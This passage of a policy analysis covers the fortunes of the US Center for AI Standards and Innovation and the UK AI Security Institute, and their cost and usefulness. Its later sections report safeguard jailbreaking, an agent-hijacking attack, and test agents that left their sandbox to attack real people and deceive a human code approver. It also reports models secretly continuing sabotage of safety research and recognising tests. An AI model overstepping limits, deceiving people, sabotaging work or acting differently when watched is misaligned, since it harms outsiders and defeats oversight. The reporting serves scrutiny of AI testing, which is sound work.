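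Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group had an interest in presenting the outcome as a bipartisan success, but its description was mostly accurate, since the tests for the most dangerous kinds of misuse continued. The bigger change was that the center now had to help American companies compete as well as check their products.

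In the new list, Lutnick gave the center the lead on "unclassified" evaluations and told it to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The word "unclassified", which became more important later, left room for someone else to lead the classified evaluations.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but he was out after four days. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said Commerce had decided to move in a different direction, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. In that account Burns was still completing new-hire paperwork, whereas Transformer described him as already in the job.

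The department gave no reason for Burns's removal. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, and Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security".

If the Post's account is right, the removal had little to do with testing. The White House objected to Burns's background, which it seems to have discovered only after Commerce had made its choice. That suggests the two communicated poorly. The removal also showed that the White House could overrule the department on who ran the center. Commerce immediately announced a replacement, Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so the removal does not suggest a plan to let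 the center decline.

Fall held the job for about three months. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in July that Fall had resigned, and a Commerce spokesperson gave no reason. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to Lutnick in August asking for the justification for Fall's departure. In the letter, he first describes Fall as having resigned but later cites public reporting that the White House "abruptly ousted" him.

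Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head of the center since Fall left. In November the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader. A vacancy that long can be ordinary slowness in filling a post, but it hurts the center whatever the reason. A small office that depends on persuasion needs someone senior with time to argue for it, and Raman also has to run all of NIST.

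### The halt to public reports

The White House was already restricting what the center could publish while Fall was in charge. NIST announced its new testing agreements in May 2026, but the announcement soon disappeared from its website. White House officials had told the center to take it down while they completed an executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

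The order Trump signed on June 2 set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and assigned it to security agencies and the Treasury. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials then told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The center kept testing models for use inside government.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks might help an attacker choose tools, and a test loses its value once developers can train their models on it. But not everyone in the administration saw the halt as a security measure. Some told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies contributed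 to Trump's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, made the first known complaint from Congress in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the National Security Agency's expertise and asked that the center be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's public tests of Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

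The halt turned out to be partial. In July CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese company's model. Its cover is dated July 8, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so this version came out on July 17 or later. On July 23 CAISI and the UK institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The last assessment before the halt that Budd cited, of a DeepSeek model, dates from May 1. The gap was therefore about eleven weeks, and it might have gone unnoticed if the instruction had not leaked.

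Two kinds of findings have not returned in the same way. One is the public report devoted to an American model, like those the two institutes published in late 2024. Some American results are still published for comparison. The report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing software exploits, against 21% for GLM-5.2. If officials worried that scores alone could help attackers, the center would presumably have left out that comparison too. They might still fear the fuller detail of a dedicated report, or they might prefer not to embarrass American companies. The public record does not show which.

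The other missing subject is Chinese censorship. The White House's AI Action Plan directed the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the latest evaluations no longer covered this, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. National security is a weak explanation for the omission, since publishing such results would embarrass China without helping attackers.

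The Associated Press overstated a real loss when it reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The center is still taking public comments on its draft guidance about uplift until February 22, 2027 (NIST website). In October, through a partnership with the center, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

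### The move toward the White House

On October 12, 2026, The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. A senior Commerce official, however, said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center with him, according to CNA's summary of the report.

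That invitation would date from about the time of Burns's removal. It suggests that Lutnick had already accepted a White House role in running the center, perhaps to keep some control of it. If so, the October plan gave the White House more control within an arrangement that was already shared. Kratsios, who had criticized NIST's tests for existential risk, would now oversee some of the people who ran its testing.

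The plan came during a wider shift in authority over AI. Eight days earlier, Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. The other leaders named in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* came from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and none came from Commerce.

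The November report that staff had begun answering informally to the White House suggests that at least part of the plan went ahead. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a finding that reaches the president's advisers directly is more likely to affect a decision, but those advisers would also have a say in whether anyone else reads it. Because the arrangement is informal, Congress has no document that sets out who may change a report before its release.

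### Winding down or taking control

Closing the institute was always the administration's simplest option. Lutnick could have done so without a vote in June 2025, when "AI safety" was deeply out of favor in Washington. He gave the institute new work instead, which is strong evidence that he wanted an office of this kind.

An official who wanted the center gone might let it decline rather than close it openly. This would cause less trouble, because leading developers valued the center and senators from both parties had tried to make it permanent. There are some signs of such a decline. The center has had no permanent head since July. A national security memo on AI threats, which the White House published in early June, mentioned security officials but not the center. The center's regular funding is still $10 million a year, as it was in March 2024, although models are now far more capable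 and take more work to test. Congress can underfund the center in this way without deciding to cut its budget.

Other evidence suggests that the administration was not winding the center down. The government lent it an extra $10 million over two years from a federal technology fund, which brought its total funding for 2026 to about $15 million. The center also signed new agreements with three developers and continued its testing.

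The staff cuts planned in February 2025 came closest to winding the institute down, and they were part of a drive against new employees everywhere. The new mission of June 2025 was a fairly mild redirection. The steps from April 2026 onward look much more like a contest over who controls the center. The White House overruled Commerce on the center's director. Cairncross stopped its public reports, which annoyed other officials. The October plan then put three of its senior people under him and Kratsios. These officials probably did not expect the center to close, since they would then have had little reason to compete for it.

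Alliances among the rivals shifted. In early June, the Journal described the executive order as a victory for both Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Nine days later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a deepening clash between them, with Cairncross complaining that the Treasury had become too involved. Lutnick, who had seemed to be losing influence, was back in favor after imposing export controls on Anthropic. Fall's role was to hold technical meetings. Transformer reported that the center's tests seem to have had little effect on the export decision, and concluded in July that the center "isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined."

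That judgment has held up better than the fear, expressed by some of the Journal's sources in June, that the halt put the center's future in jeopardy. But it offers the center's supporters little comfort, because absorption can preserve the testing while ending the center's ability to publish its findings, which is what made a civilian tester useful to people outside government.

### The British comparison

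Britain's renaming of its institute in February 2025 mildly redirected it away from subjects, such as bias, that American Republicans also disliked. Lutnick's renaming of the American institute four months later took it in much the same direction.

The UK government left its institute's funding and technical staff in place, and the institute went on publishing findings about American models. Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times that of the US center and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press put the funding gap at about eight to one, but that figure excludes the US center's loan.

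The UK institute has also moved closer to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The whole institute moved to the Cabinet Office, whereas the American plan from October would take three officials out of a small office. Closeness to political leaders can strengthen a testing body if it moves intact and can still publish.

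Britain's institute has its own weakness, because no British minister controls its access to models. That access was interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026, which showed that a testing body can have plenty of money and staff and still run short of models to test.

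## The argument from cost

The Trump administration defended the NIST layoffs of 2025 as a way to make government more efficient. This was a weak budget argument, because closing the institute would have saved very little. The argument is better if it also includes the technical staff that testing requires, whom other employers badly want, and the time of the developers' own engineers. If a release waits for the tests, everyone who would have used the new model waits too. The loss from that delay appears in no budget and could be many times larger than the costs that do. Someone can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still think that a testing body's benefits are too small to justify the money, staff time and delay.

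### What the institutes spend

Press reports give the UK institute's funding as £66 million, £240 million or £360 million. The first two figures match an official table in which DSIT (2025), the science department that then housed the institute, listed £66 million for the financial year to March 2026 and planned £240 million over the next four years, at £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had reported the £240 million in June 2025, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The yearly budget was therefore due to fall by 9% and then stay flat, although DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations".

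The £360 million figure comes from the New York Times report in The Indian Express, which gave no breakdown. The £66 million and £240 million add up to £306 million, so the other £54 million may be money from before April 2025. All these figures predate October 2026, when HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over how long. If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, that would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million a year.

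Congress has given the US center $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An extra $10 million came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), from the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, calls this money an investment and does not mention repayment. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger center, calls it a loan and counts half of it toward fiscal 2026, for a total of $15 million that year.

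The loan explains most of the gap between the two published comparisons with Britain. Transformer counted half the loan, for a total of $15 million. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times that total, which matches Transformer's "almost six times". Without the loan, the total is $10 million and the ratio is 8.8, slightly more than the eight to one that the Associated Press reported. The Associated Press probably used the £60 million planned for the current British financial year, which is worth $80 million, exactly eight times $10 million. It also had some reason to leave out the loan, because it was writing in November, after fiscal 2026 had ended on September 30.

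Staff numbers are rougher. The New York Times counted about 100 employees at the UK institute, while a Bloomberg column in Mint counted more than 100 technical staff alone. Transformer put the British staff at more than three times the American, which suggests that the US center has about 30 people. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for a similar number, 28, and leave nothing for computing power. If the center is that small, the three senior officials whom the White House planned to move in October were about a tenth of its staff.

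Closing either body would save its parent organization only a small share of its budget. The UK institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of the research spending that DSIT planned for the same four years. The US center's $10 million is less than 1% of the $1.1 billion account that funds NIST's laboratories. But even a small sum can be wasted, so supporters also need to show that the institutes prevent enough harm to justify the spending.

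### How much harm a testing body must prevent

A testing body that might help prevent a disaster pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least its annual cost divided by the harm the disaster would do. The UK institute costs £66 million a year. If the disaster would do £10 billion of harm, a figure chosen only for illustration, the institute would have to lower the yearly chance by at least 0.66 percentage points, which amounts to preventing one such disaster about every 150 years.

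How demanding this target is depends on how likely the disaster would be without the institute. If the chance were 10% a year, the institute would need to remove about a fifteenth of the risk. At 2% a year, it would need to remove a third. Below 0.66%, the institute could not justify its budget by this disaster alone, even if it eliminated the risk. People who agree on the budget and the quality of the tests can therefore still disagree about closing the institute, because they disagree about how likely the disaster is. The US center costs less, at $15 million a year, so it would need to reduce the chance of the same £10 billion harm by only 0.11 percentage points.

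The calculation leaves out risk aversion and harms short of catastrophe, both of which favor the institutes. It treats a certain loss of £66 million as equivalent to a 0.66% chance of losing £10 billion, but most people who insure their homes pay more than their expected loss to avoid a ruinous one. An institute that prevented one £66 million cyberattack each year would also break even without ever stopping a catastrophe.

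An institute's test lowers the risk only if it finds a problem that someone then fixes, and the institute should be credited only with the reduction beyond what developers and private testers would have achieved anyway. Nobody can observe a change of 0.66 percentage points in the yearly chance of something that has never happened, so the break-even figure shows what each side has to believe but not which side is right.

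### Adding the cost of delay

Suppose testing delays n models a year by w weeks each, and each week of delay to one model costs the public v. The yearly cost rises to B + n × w × v, and the required fall in risk becomes (B + n × w × v) / L.

If five models a year are held for two weeks each and a week's delay costs £10 million, the delays add £100 million a year, which is more than the UK institute's budget. If a week's delay costs £100 million, they add £1 billion a year. The table shows how much the institute would then need to reduce yearly risk to justify these costs. The table's harm and delay figures are illustrations, not estimates.

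| Harm the institute might prevent | No delay | Delay at £10 million a week | Delay at £100 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 6.6 points | 16.6 points | Impossible (over 100) |
| £10 billion | 0.66 points | 1.66 points | 10.7 points |
| £100 billion | 0.07 points | 0.17 points | 1.07 points |

Delaying a model could plausibly cost £100 million a week, if 100 million people would each have gained £1 a week more from it than from the model they already had. At that rate, delaying five models by a day each would cost more than the institute's annual budget. This is the critics' best argument, and supporters do not answer it by saying only that the institutes are cheap.

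The cost of delay is easy to overstate, though. The public loses only the new model's improvement over the older or rival models people use in the meantime. A developer's lost sales are the wrong measure, because customers keep that money. Only delay that the institute causes should count, and an institute that tests a model while the developer is still running its own checks may cause none. Most of the people who wait would live outside Britain, so a fair calculation that counts their losses must also count harm to foreigners, which raises L.

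There is little sign that either institute has caused long delays. Neither can hold up a release, and the known test times are short. The UK institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours in spring 2026, according to the New York Times. Other officials caused the best-known American delays of 2026. The US center had little influence on the export controls on Anthropic's models, and Transformer reported that it had just as little when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Closing the center would not have brought any of those models out sooner. For now, w seems to be close to zero, so the "no delay" column applies. A law that made every release wait for a government test would raise w.

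Developers' engineering time adds much less. As another illustration, ten engineers working with the testers for two weeks on each of five models, at £20,000 per engineer per week, would cost £2 million a year. The companies don't seem to find the burden heavy. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US center more money. In Britain, the industry association techUK asked for more funding for the institute before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the extra £120 million "a welcome win". Large companies may have other reasons to want a government tester, but they would be unlikely to lobby for something that seriously slowed them down.

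### Whether testing increases adoption

Some supporters reply that testing can earn back its cost, because customers buy more AI when they trust it. In March 2025, when the US institute's future was in doubt, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* argued that rushing untested models to market would "scare away individual and institutional customers" who want reliable products. The British Treasury similarly said that its October 2026 security package, which included the extra money for the UK institute, would give investors confidence and help drive adoption.

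Neither the Treasury nor Brookings offered any data on adoption. The Treasury was promoting its own spending, and most of the package was for other things, such as cyber defense and a biosecurity laboratory. Brookings relied on a comparison with facial recognition. Since 2017 NIST has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and it ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product.

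The comparison supports a kind of testing that the institutes mostly don't do. NIST's ranking shows how often facial recognition systems misidentify people, which a police force wants to know when choosing one. But a hospital choosing a chatbot learns little of use from a test of whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Buyers also need to see the results, and the US center no longer publishes dedicated reports on American models. Brookings's example of a test that warned businesses about a risky model came from a private security firm, Enkrypt AI, which tested DeepSeek's R1.

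Testing could also reduce adoption by exposing faults. That may be the right result if the product is bad, but it means a trustworthy tester can't promise to increase sales.

The reply is more convincing for government buyers. In March 2026 the US center agreed to help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose suitable benchmarks and try the models out in real federal work. The two agencies also planned to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, so that each would not have to develop its own tests. This could plausibly save money and speed up purchases, but the amount it would save is uncertain. GSA said in 2024 that central testing aimed to save the government "billions of dollars" but published no calculation. If each evaluation cost $1 million, the center would have to make 1,000 of them unnecessary to save $1 billion.

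Even a small effect on trust could cover the UK institute's budget, since testing would only have to lead people to use AI in ways worth an extra £66 million a year. Nobody could detect a change that small in an economy of about £3 trillion. The claim that testing pays for itself this way may well be true, but it is too weakly supported to justify public funding on its own.

### Pay and recruitment

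Government pay limits restrict how much expertise a larger budget can buy. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, other than its senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and the New York Times reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even if 100 people earned the maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover overheads, computing power and outside research. The institute lists more than £15 million in grants for such research, probably spread over several years. The extra £120 million can quickly buy more of these things, but the institute can hire experienced researchers only as fast as it finds people willing to take a pay cut.

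Because pay is low, the institute's budget also understates its cost to the economy. If 20 of its researchers could each produce £1.5 million more a year at a company, the economy would forgo £30 million a year, which raises the break-even point in the £10 billion example by 0.3 percentage points. These figures are again illustrative, and company pay is an imperfect guide to public benefit, since some of it reflects rivals bidding for the same few people. Some of the institute's staff came from universities and AI safety organizations, as the column in Mint noted. Hiring them takes researchers away from other public-interest work, and a critic could fairly ask whether they do more good in government.

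American officials also have to compete with private-sector pay. The Institute for Progress used a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, as the midpoint for technical staff, and said senior researchers would need special arrangements to earn more. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who had complained a year earlier that NIST had lost its way with safety tests, told a House committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Short stays make recruitment easier, but the center then has to keep replacing people who have just learned to run its tests.

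Job security also matters. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025), by a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned that the planned NIST layoffs would make AI experts think twice about government work. The Biden administration had aimed to hire more than 500 AI and technology specialists in the year to September 2025 and had reported 250 AI hires by October 2024. The paper compared the 497 planned dismissals with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022, which exaggerates the loss because many of the 497 worked on chip manufacturing. But the warning about recruitment holds even though the layoffs turned out much smaller. A researcher considering a pay cut to join the US center in late 2026 would also know how quickly it had lost its last two directors.

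## Whether government tests find anything that matters

A testing body is worth funding only if it finds problems that somebody then acts on, and some critics doubt that it can. Daniel Lyons made this case for the American Enterprise Institute in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (May 2026), when the White House was reportedly considering a system of government approval like the one for new drugs. Lyons argued that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model's behavior emerges from billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs. Developers with full access to their own models still can't predict or eliminate hallucinations, the confident false statements that models sometimes make. He conceded that a government certificate might reduce some risks, but thought it would provide "at most a false sense of security".

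Lyons also thought developers were better placed to find the problems. Anthropic's own tests showed that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit security flaws. Without a government order, Anthropic kept the model from the public and let selected companies use it to improve their defenses.

The two institutes report what a model did under test and don't issue certificates. Successful attacks are much more informative than failed ones. If testers get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, they have proved that it can happen, whereas a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't manage it in the time it had. Lyons has a good objection to treating a failed attack as proof of safety, but it doesn't apply to successful ones. His point about unpredictability even favors testing, because if nobody can tell from a model's design what it will do, someone has to run it to find out.

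### The test of Mythos Preview

The UK institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 with its usual cyber puzzles and simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them.

The harder test was "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer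 network that came first. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

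Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the attempts were independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but the improvement on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck because no model had completed it before.

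Lyons is right that Anthropic found the danger first, and the institute's account describes no change that Anthropic made because of the test. The test was valuable because someone other than Anthropic had done it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounted that skeptics accused Anthropic, which was describing its own product, of exaggerating. Governments had to decide quickly whether to believe the company, and the British results gave them evidence from outside it. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he was leaving the institute after serving as its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving said that the British government, other governments and outside experts had taken up the Mythos results widely.

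### Attacks on safeguards

Developers have changed more in response to the institutes' attacks on their safeguards than to measurements of what their models can do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such campaign. From May to August 2025, the UK institute attacked the protections against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some restrictions removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations for danger, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

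The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by fixing product settings that let harmful material through unchecked, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its filters. The institute then attacked the safeguards again, and by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. The institute concluded that OpenAI had substantially strengthened the safeguards.

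AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, The Indian Express reported. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That increase probably understates how much safeguards have improved, because the testers have been getting better too. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

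Protections against hacking have held up less well. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI put much more effort into the next model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document published with the model in July, says that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 chip-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and further work on the safeguards reduced that figure to zero.

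The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before release, but the institute expected further testing to find more like them.

This record supports both sides. The institute found weaknesses that remained after a very large automated search, which is a good reason to want an outside tester. But the developer released the model even though its tester expected more, and the institute could not prevent this. It would have been wrong to read the test as approval of the model, though OpenAI's own document made this clear.

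A criminal would probably need more hours than the testers did, because the testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its filters, none of which a criminal would have. Blocking jailbreaks one at a time will never stop them all, but it can make each new one harder to find, and an attacker who needs weeks of expert work may choose an easier method or get caught.

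### Whether the American center finds anything

Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. OpenAI's card supports this. Its sections on outside tests of hacking ability and safeguards, where the center's work would be most likely to appear, describe the UK institute and private testers but do not mention the center.

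But the pattern is recent and does not hold for every card. In the card for GPT-5.5, the previous model, OpenAI gave the center's cyber evaluation its own section, next to one on the British evaluation. The center has also made at least one important finding, which OpenAI described in its 2025 account. In July of that year, the center found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The center's staff first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless, but then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

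That is as clear a case as any on public record of a government test that mattered, because the product was already on sale. It also came from the smaller and less well-funded of the two bodies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work and reports that the company gave both teams access to its systems at various stages of development.

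All these accounts come from the institutes themselves or from companies that benefit from looking cooperative. Both look good when testers find a flaw and the company fixes it in a day. Still, a company has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product, and the details are specific enough to be embarrassing.

It is less clear why OpenAI's next card didn't credit the center. White House officials had told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments, and they may have been equally cautious about what developers could publish. The center may have shared its findings privately with OpenAI or security agencies, or it may have found less than the UK institute did. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the missing credit is weak evidence that the center is bad at testing. But a member of Congress deciding whether to fund the center can't easily count unpublished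 findings in its favor.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

American and British testers have little influence over the developers of foreign models. The two countries' institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released it. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, within days, after which anyone could run their own copy.

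The testers used two measures, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

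| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. Even so, the test showed that the Chinese model had not caught up, which governments wanted to know, though it once completed an attack that no model had completed before April.

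The scores understate how useful Kimi K3 might be to a criminal. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. A criminal who downloads it therefore gets roughly the ability that the testers measured, but would have to get past a stronger American model's safeguards to get the same help from it.

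TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights, and there is no public sign that the company changed anything because of the test. If the finding matters, it is because it helps defenders. AISI estimated in July that two other recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Once a closed model shows a new ability to break into networks, a hospital or water company may therefore have only about half a year to prepare before criminals can download something similar. No developer had an obvious reason to produce that estimate, especially for a rival's models.

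### When the agents attacked real people

Days after that assessment appeared, the UK institute discovered that one of its own tests had gone badly wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, AI agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

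Nobody had told the agents to do this, but the institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone either, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute had given the agents a difficult task, let them use the internet and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. In others, the agents had what they needed to solve it properly but still went outside the exercise.

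Critics can use this incident as strong evidence for their case. Lyons worried that government testing would give the public a false sense of security, and the institute seems to have had a false sense of security about its own laboratory. The activity began on July 25, but nothing was monitoring the test as it ran, and the institute noticed only on July 28, when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. An earlier test had also given it a warning. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, published on July 9, mentions that the model had responded to an impossible task in the institute's tests by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The institute later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider giving agents open internet access as they became more capable.

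The institute's supporters can point out that finding dangerous behavior is its job. The institute said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, published an account of its own mistakes, and began adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. But the institute sells no models, and the episode made it look careless.

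As part of the investigation, the institute repeatedly edited Mythos 5's record of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. It reported in October that the model attacked just as often after these edits. The model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then went ahead. It also mistook real people for simulated ones but never the reverse, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

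*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's own analysis. When the company restarted the model from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Those replays started when the agent was already deep in a frustrating task, so the 83% figure does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests that the attack was caused partly by the model and not only by the institute's setup.

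Two things followed that might not have happened otherwise. AISI built a new simulated test for this kind of attack, and by late September it had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior in its models from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but several of these did not involve AISI, so the British test explains at most part of the change.

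Private testing was no safer that summer. Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in tests built by an outside partner, in which a setup error connected models to the internet when they were supposed to be isolated. Closing the UK institute would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the companies would still have tested their models. Lyons offered Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview as proof that developers can police themselves. They sometimes can, but the Hugging Face attack complicates that argument because a developer's own test caused it.

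### What a clean result is worth

A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The UK institute tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research, for example by deliberately doing the work badly, and found no confirmed cases in ordinary research tasks. The institute then placed the model in situations where sabotage had already begun. The model continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those runs it planned the sabotage in its reasoning without telling the user.

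The model also showed that it recognized it was in a test in 3.2% of the ordinary runs and 9% of the others. The true rates may be higher, since it may have recognized a test without showing it. The institute warned that this recognition limits how far anyone can rely on the low rates of sabotage. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, it will look safer than it is, and Lyons's phrase about false security would be accurate.

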